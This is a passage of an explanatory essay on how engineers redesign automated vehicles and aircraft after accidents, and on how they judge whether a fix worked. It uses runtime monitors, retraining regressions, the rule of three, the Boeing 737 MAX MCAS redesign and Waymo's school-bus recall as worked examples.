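Designers need some idea of why the first sensor was wrong, because a second one of the same type may be wrong for the same reason. If raindrops caused false readings in one lidar, they could do the same in three. The two angle-of-attack sensors on the right of the A330 had the same weakness.

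Extra sensors also mean more sensor faults. In the same example, the chance that at least one of three sensors is wrong is about 3%, so the craft has to handle disagreements about three times as often as a single sensor would be wrong. The software that handles these disagreements also needs testing, and engineers may rarely see it operate in normal service.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler check that can override or limit a component while it operates. On the uncrewed boat, a monitor could stop the engine whenever radar showed an object ahead within the boat's stopping distance, whatever the camera's detector reported. To build the monitor, designers would need to know which outputs are dangerous and why nothing stopped them last time, but not which earlier part went wrong.

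This makes monitors attractive for learned components. Kroll and Berzins point out that if designers can define bounds within which all behaviour is safe, they can make strong claims about a component without predicting what it will do within those bounds. Kroll and Berzins also warn that such claims rest on assumptions that are hard to validate.

Suppose the boat's automated control gives one dangerous output per 10,000 hours, and the monitor catches 99% of dangerous outputs. The rate that remains is

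(1 ÷ 10,000) × (1 ÷ 100) = 1 per million hours.

The monitor makes the boat a hundred times safer only if it misses just 1% of the dangerous outputs that the control system actually produces. It may miss a much larger share if the two systems fail for the same reason.

A shared sensor is a common way for this to happen. Imagine that the monitor uses the same camera as the detector. When haze hides a fishing boat from the camera, the detector misses it, and so does the monitor. Let *s* be the share of dangerous outputs with a cause that also blinds the monitor. The monitor catches none of those and 99% of the rest, so the remaining rate is

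(1 ÷ 10,000) × [*s* + 0.01(1 − *s*)]

| Share of dangerous outputs that also blind the monitor | One uncaught dangerous output per |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 hours |
| 1% | 500,000 hours |
| 10% | 92,000 hours |
| 50% | 20,000 hours |
| 100% | 10,000 hours |

A shared cause behind just 1% of the dangerous outputs doubles the remaining risk. At 10%, the monitor makes the boat only about nine times safer instead of a hundred times safer.

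Ordinary tests may not reveal this. If engineers plant wrong steering commands in recordings from clear days, the monitor may catch 99% of them because the camera can see every obstacle. At sea, the bad commands would come mostly in haze, which these recordings don't include.

Giving the monitor its own radar would reduce *s*, but probably not to zero. A small fibreglass boat in rough water can be hard to find with either sensor. The two systems may also share a power supply, a clock or a position signal. Designers can build a monitor without knowing why the detector failed, but then they can't estimate *s* well and so can't be sure how much safety the monitor adds.

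False alarms are the other difficulty. If a monitor checks once a second and one check in a million gives a false alarm, there will be a false alarm about every 278 hours, or about 36 for each dangerous output. Operators may then be tempted to switch the monitor off or delay its response, as Uber delayed automatic braking in Tempe.

Each false alarm also triggers an intervention, so the intervention has to be safe in itself. Stopping the engine is reasonable for a boat in open water but not for a drone in the air. The protections on Qantas flight 72 were a kind of monitor too, and they did harm by pitching the plane down in response to false data.

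### Retraining on the failure

Engineers retrain a detector by adding images similar to the one it got wrong to its training data, so they have to know which similarities matter. If the detector missed the fishing boat because of haze, they need more images of boats in haze. If it missed the boat because the boat was drifting and had no wake, hazy images of moving boats would not help.

Adding only the accident image is a poor substitute. One image among a million would barely affect training. Engineers could repeat it thousands of times, but the network might then learn to recognise that picture and still miss the next boat in haze. In both cases, the new network might find the boat in a replay of the accident, but that would be little evidence that it could find other boats.

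Retraining can also cause new errors, because it may change every weight in the network. Suppose the old network missed 300 boats in a set of test images and the new one misses 250. The new network might find 150 of the boats that the old one missed but miss 100 that the old one found. The score has improved, but the craft may now fail in situations where operators had learned to trust it. The side effects of a hand-written rule are easier to control, because engineers can read the rule to see which situations it affects.

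### Narrower limits and closer supervision

Designers can leave the system unchanged and restrict where or when it operates. An operator might keep the uncrewed boat in port when visibility is below two kilometres. This doesn't require understanding the network, but it does require a good idea of which conditions contributed to the accident. After the Pendleton crashes, a ban on flying in rain would have been a natural choice if rain had caused false lidar readings. If there was no rain that day, as the NTSB's final report reportedly records, the ban would not have reduced the risk of another crash.

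A limit also has to depend on a condition that the craft or its operator can measure. Fog can form after a boat has left port, and a boat that judges visibility by camera may get it wrong because of the same weakness the limit is meant to guard against. Limits also cost money, because a craft earns nothing while it waits for better weather, so its owner has a reason to relax them after a few months without an accident.

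With closer supervision, a person does the job of the runtime monitor. Designers must establish that the person could see the danger and would have time to act. According to Kroll and Berzins, human supervisors often fail because they misread which mode the system is in, come to depend on it, tire of alarms or of watching, or lose the skills they need to take over.

Staying attentive is hard when dangerous outputs are rare. If a craft gives one per 10,000 hours, someone who watches it for 1,800 hours a year will see one about every five and a half years. Watching five craft at once would give that person more practice, with about one a year, but leave less attention for each craft. The operator in Tempe and the remote pilot on Lake Erie were both supposed to guard against such outputs by watching for them. An instruction to watch more carefully is quick and easy to issue after an accident,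 but there is little reason to expect it to work for long unless the displays, workload or training also change.

### Removing the learned component

Harper repeats advice that several safety engineers gave in an online discussion in 2000. Anyone facing a demand to put AI into a safety-critical system should first try to redesign the system without it. If the customer refuses, they should isolate the AI or interlock it with conventional parts. If that is impossible, they should withdraw from the project.

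To remove a part, designers need only know that it erred, or be unwilling to keep a part they can't explain. Removal reliably prevents another error by the same network, but it does not guarantee a safer craft, because something else has to do the network's job. If designers replace a camera detector with radar alone, the craft may miss small boats that the camera would have found in good weather. If they replace the detector with a person on a video link, they take on the weaknesses of human supervision.

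The advice is easier to follow when a vessel can operate without the learned component. A vessel that can navigate by radar and charts could still go to sea without its camera detector, but one that needs the detector to avoid other boats would have to stay in port. That may be the right outcome until somebody has a better design.

### How developers respond in practice

Public records contain little information about which of these measures developers choose. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile mostly from news reports, was inspired by aviation's accident records. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the database's 962 incidents and found 48 with a tagged response from a developer, an operator or another party involved. Editors began tagging responses in 2023, and only 5.8% of the incidents added since then have one.

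Even a tagged response may not describe a redesign, because a public acknowledgement of the incident is enough for the tag. A developer may also explain what went wrong and how it will prevent a repeat. Companies can repair their software without telling anyone, so the low figure does not show that developers changed nothing, but it does mean that other developers seldom get to learn from the repairs.

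Richards and colleagues found no support for their expectation that developers would be held to account more often when it was clear who they were. Many incidents involving large technology companies drew few formal responses or none. They found tentative evidence that harmed organisations received more substantial responses than harmed individual users. The database overrepresents events that interest the press, so these patterns may not hold for AI incidents in general.

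The database covers incidents ranging from deepfake scams to car crashes, and only some of these types of incident have official investigators. Richards and colleagues mention that a researcher, Macrae, drew 24 detailed sources of risk from a fatal crash between an autonomous vehicle and a pedestrian. He could do this because public investigators had published detailed reports. Airworthiness directives have a similar advantage over press coverage, because the FAA has to publish the required change and the reasons for it.

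### Whether to wait for a diagnosis

The main objection to redesigning first is that the original fault stays in the system. For example, a monitor may catch most of a detector's errors, but if the monitor fails, the craft is as dangerous as it was before the redesign. Managers may also have less reason to pay for an investigation into the cause once the accidents stop.

Added parts also make the system more complex. In a machine with 1,000 parts, one more part creates 1,000 new pairs that could fail together, and 499,500 new groups of three. Perrow's work on system accidents suggests that some of these combinations will matter and that nobody will have thought of them. For example, Airbus added the A330's 1.2-second hold to solve one problem, and the hold later allowed another. Airbus had understood the first problem, so this example shows that any redesign can introduce a fault, but not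 that waiting for a diagnosis would prevent it.

People can be hurt while the investigation continues. If each of a fleet's 6,000 airliners flies eight hours a day, the fleet flies 48,000 hours a day. An unexplained fault that causes one serious upset per million flight hours would then cause one about every three weeks, and more than 50 during an investigation as long as the Qantas one.

Grounding the fleet until the cause is found would prevent those upsets, but it is hard to defend as a general rule because some investigations never find the cause. Investigators never identified the trigger of the Qantas sensor fault, so under this rule every A330 would still be grounded.

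The reply is convincing for measures that work whatever the cause, such as rolling back to a version with a good record or Airbus's correction to its algorithm. It is much weaker for retraining, because designers who guess wrong about the cause may change the whole network without fixing the error.

Designers can also plan a redesign so that it helps investigators diagnose the cause. Suppose a company runs 100 uncrewed boats for 2,000 hours each a year and fits them with the monitor described above. At one dangerous output per 10,000 hours, the fleet will produce about 20 a year. If the monitor catches nearly all of them and the boats save the sensor data each time, investigators can compare these failures without needing a collision for each one. They will not learn about the cases that the monitor misses, which may be the most dangerous.

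The company also has to keep the old software and weights, and any failed hardware. Once it has updated every boat, these may be the only way to replay the original accident.

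## How to tell whether a redesign has worked

After updating its fleet, a company needs to know whether the same accident can happen again. A few months without an accident are weak evidence, because most serious failures are so rare that the fleet would probably have gone that long without one even without the redesign. If engineers understand the faulty step, they can show by analysis that the same sequence of events can no longer cause harm. If they don't, they have to rely on tests and operating experience, which can take far longer than most companies expect.

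### Proof by analysis

False lidar readings made Amazon's drones cut their motors in mid-air. Suppose a filter against such errors lets each reading lower the software's height estimate by at most 2 metres, and the software takes ten readings a second. From 66 metres up, the software then needs at least 33 readings, or 3.3 seconds, to register the ground.

This is true for every series of false readings, including ones that nobody has tested or imagined. The same argument shows that the filter doesn't prevent a crash caused by false readings that last longer than 3.3 seconds. Airbus could argue this way about its correction to the A330's algorithm after Qantas flight 72, although nobody knew what had triggered the spikes.

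Kroll and Berzins distinguish between verification, which means checking a system's behaviour against its specification, and validation, which means checking whether the specification captures what people wanted. Analysing the filter is verification. The drone could meet its specification and still lose power in the air for some other reason, so the engineers also have to look for other sequences of events that end in the same harm.

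Analysis is much harder for a neural network. Engineers can sometimes prove that no tiny change to the pixels of one image would alter the network's answer, but they can't prove that it will find every fishing boat in haze, because nobody can define that set of images mathematically. They may still be able to prove that the conventional code around the network limits how sharply the boat can turn.

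### The rule of three

Without such a proof, engineers have to count hours. Suppose failures happen at random at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The chance of getting through *n* hours without one is

e⁻ʳⁿ

where e is about 2.718. By convention, statisticians reject a rate if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't reject is therefore the one for which

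e⁻ʳⁿ = 0.05

*rn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

*r* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 hours without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of one per 1,000 hours. The true rate may be much lower.

The Qantas pitch-down was the only one of its kind in about 28 million flight hours. If Airbus had been unable to analyse its algorithm, it would have needed 3 × 28 million = 84 million hours without another pitch-down just to show that the new rate was below the old estimate, and 840 million to show a tenfold improvement. Another 28 million hours without one would have been weak evidence, because an unchanged fleet would have had a 37% chance of the same result.

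The table compares this with the fleet of 100 uncrewed boats that produced one dangerous output per 10,000 hours. The assumed operating time is 2,000 hours a year for each boat and 4,000 hours a year for each of 1,000 airliners.

| Failure before the redesign | Clean hours to show a rate below the old estimate | Clean hours to show a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Boats: one in 10,000 hours | 30,000 (8 weeks) | 300,000 (18 months) |
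| Airliners: one in 28 million hours | 84 million (21 years) | 840 million (210 years) |

Even these figures are optimistic. The rate before the redesign is based on one event, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one in 5 million hours to one in a billion. If one failure occurs during the count, the upper limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the airliners would need to fly 133 million hours instead of 84 million.

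The hours also have to come from conditions like those in which the failure occurs. If the boats spend only 1% of their 30,000 hours in haze, they have just 300 hours there, and the upper limit for those conditions is one failure per 100 hours. After a software update, hours on the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one, so a company that releases new software every month may never have enough hours on any version.

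Engineers can shorten the wait by counting a more common event that precedes the accident. Boats rarely collide, but a detector may often report vessels late, and a successful redesign should make late reports rarer within weeks. If engineers know the trigger, such as thick haze, they can also produce it on purpose. After 300 trials in thick haze without a miss, for example, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1% per trial. Partial knowledge of the cause can therefore save years of waiting, even when it isn't enough for a proof.

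### Regressions after retraining

Engineers call it a regression when a retrained network fails on an input that its predecessor handled correctly. In 2021, Sijie Yan and colleagues at Amazon measured regressions on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Replacing a small network with a larger one cut the error rate from about 30% to about 25%. The larger network corrected roughly twice as many errors as it introduced, but there were still regressions on about 4% of all the test images.

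Those two networks had different designs, so we can't tell from the figure how many regressions a modest round of retraining would cause. Yan and colleagues also trained new networks to stay close to the old one wherever the old one had been right, which reduced regressions but did not eliminate them.

Engineers therefore have to compare the old and new networks image by image, and look most closely at the scenes where an error would be dangerous. If both networks handle all of 300 recorded encounters with small boats in haze, the rule of three again implies that the new one could still fail in up to 1% of similar encounters. A fleet with 10,000 of these encounters a year could then have up to 100 failures that the old network would have avoided.

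### Old logs and simulation

Engineers can test a new detector by itself fairly by running it on old images. This is a much weaker test of the whole boat, because once the redesigned boat would have left the original course, the old images no longer show what its cameras would have recorded.

Engineers can use an old log to show that the new software would have given a better first command, but not that the encounter would have ended safely. They have the same problem if they run the new software silently on board while the old software steers, because they get new images only from places where the old software took the boat. A boat that turns away earlier may pass closer to a third vessel, which seldom happened under the old software and so appears in few of the logs.

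In a simulator, engineers can follow each decision to its outcome and repeat one encounter thousands of times with different haze, waves and behaviour by the other skipper. But they learn only about the hazards included in the simulator. After a million simulated encounters without a collision, the upper limit on the simulated collision rate is three per million, and the rate at sea may be higher. Kroll and Berzins expect systems built from data to do worse in real use than in laboratory tests. A sensible check is to use the simulator to predict the results of trials on the water before anyone runs them.

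### The Boeing 737 MAX

A first fix can fail even when engineers understand the fault. Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed shortly after takeoff from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

Investigators explained the 737 MAX failure, which involved conventional automation and no learned component. The aircraft had an automatic trim function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), MCAS was meant to improve the aircraft's pitch handling at certain speeds and angles of attack. If the angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down.

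According to FAA (2020), MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which a repair shop had miscalibrated on the Lion Air aircraft. When the sensor falsely indicated a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could counter this with a trim switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed again five seconds later. Each push moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount from its current position. After several pushes, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the elevators.

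Nine days after the Lion Air accident, the FAA issued an emergency directive that required crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabilizer moved without a command. Boeing also sent pilots a bulletin. The directive did not mention MCAS, according to FlightGlobal. The FAA called it an interim action and told Boeing to work on the software. Until the new software was ready, a faulty sensor could still set off the same repeated nose-down pushes, and only the crew could prevent a crash.

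In a risk analysis dated 3 December 2018, the FAA estimated that MCAS, if left uncorrected, could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The agency assumed that 1% of crews would fail to carry out the directive. Boeing later told FlightGlobal that an FAA review board had considered the directive and the bulletin sufficient until the software was ready.

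The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the exact estimate as 15.4 crashes over 40 years, or about one every two and a half years. The Ethiopian crash came 97 days after the analysis. At the estimated average rate, the chance of a crash that soon was about 10%, and the actual chance was lower because only a small part of the eventual fleet was flying. The crash is good reason to doubt the estimate, though a single crash can't prove it wrong. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that the method takes something qualitative and "makes it look quantitative".

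The weak point was probably the assumption about pilots. In September 2019 the NTSB expressed concern that the crews in both accidents had not responded to MCAS as Boeing's safety assessments assumed. The pilots had to deal with several alarms and alerts at once. A written procedure can't remove that difficulty, and analysis can't prove that a crew will follow the procedure in time.

The redesign that followed mostly changed the software. MCAS now uses both angle-of-attack sensors, so one false reading shouldn't activate it. It can push only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it stops while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft. In the old design, MCAS kept pushing for as long as the fault continued, and each push added to the stabilizer's movement. With a single limited push, a longer fault no longer moves the stabilizer further. The limit also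 gives some protection if both sensors are wrong together.

While reviewing the safety analysis of the whole system, Boeing and the FAA also found a possible computer failure that neither accident had revealed. It was very unlikely, but it would have required pilots to react quickly. Operating experience would probably not have revealed it for a very long time. Boeing added a monitor that detects and shuts down wrong stabilizer commands from the flight-control computers.

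The FAA spent more than 22 months and 60,000 staff hours on its review, which included about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests and an analysis of over 4,000 hours of company testing. Under the rule of three, 4,000 hours without a failure show only that the failure rate is below one per 1,300 hours, which is far too weak a guarantee for an airliner. Test crews deliberately create failures, so an hour of testing is stronger evidence than an hour of ordinary flying, but the case for the new MCAS still depends mainly on analysis. A board of experts who had taken no part in the original certification checked that analysis, as did the aviation authorities of other countries, which reviewed the same data from Boeing.

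### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is a useful example because dated software releases, official findings and video from school buses are public. Nothing comparable exists for a drone or an uncrewed boat.

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives Waymo's account of why its cars sometimes drove on. The cars had long included features to stop them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could now calculate that it was in the bus's way, and drive on while the bus was still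 signalling.

This was a regression, because the older features caused the problem only in combination with the new predictions. Waymo did not say whether the new method was a learned component or whether the change involved retraining. Rerunning older logs might have revealed the fault, because both vehicles' positions would have matched the recording until the car received the wrong command to move.

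Waymo's engineers noticed more of these events in October. They changed the software so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of its way, and installed the update on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December, Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

The violations continued after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. A letter from the Austin school district, quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo's statement. Those five are weak evidence against the remedy, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. On 24 November, NHTSA was still asking Waymo whether it had implemented a fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Later violations are stronger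 evidence. By mid-January the district had counted 24, the latest on 12 January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, gives 23 for Austin and another nine for Atlanta since May 2025.

The 12 January case shows how a repair can be correct and still not prevent the harm. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car drove on. Waymo's recall report doesn't mention remote assistants, and changing the priority between two driving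 rules would not correct a person's wrong answer.

There may have been other causes too. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the district in December to review the collection of data on different bus lights and conditions. This suggests that the cars had trouble recognising some signals, but Waymo has not confirmed it.

To tell whether its update worked, Waymo has to compare its cars before and after the update. Its defence was that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, which doesn't show whether the update worked, even if it's true. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus on 12 January, and CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying that human drivers in Austin had committed over 10,000 such violations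 a year.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. The periods before and after the update differ in length, so this count alone doesn't show that the update failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update, and the period since then includes about nine months of school. If the update had cut the rate by 70%, those nine months would still produce as many incidents as 2.7 months at the old rate, which is more than in the original two months.

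Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The 12 citations in the recall report fell within 50 days, or about seven a month. Schools were open for roughly four and a half months between April and early November. With no citations in that time, the upper limit on the new rate is 3 ÷ 4.5, or about 0.7 a month, less than a tenth of the earlier rate.

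If the statement is accurate, it is good evidence that something improved. But a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation. Waymo may also have changed much else since November 2025, so the improvement doesn't show that the recall remedy was responsible. Waymo could provide better evidence by publishing, for each software version, how many school buses its cars met and how many they passed illegally.

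The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, which would have protected the children whatever the cause. Waymo refused, according to CBS News. It responded differently when its cars later entered closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred the cars from its freeways in November 2026 and Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the US while it worked on a remedy.
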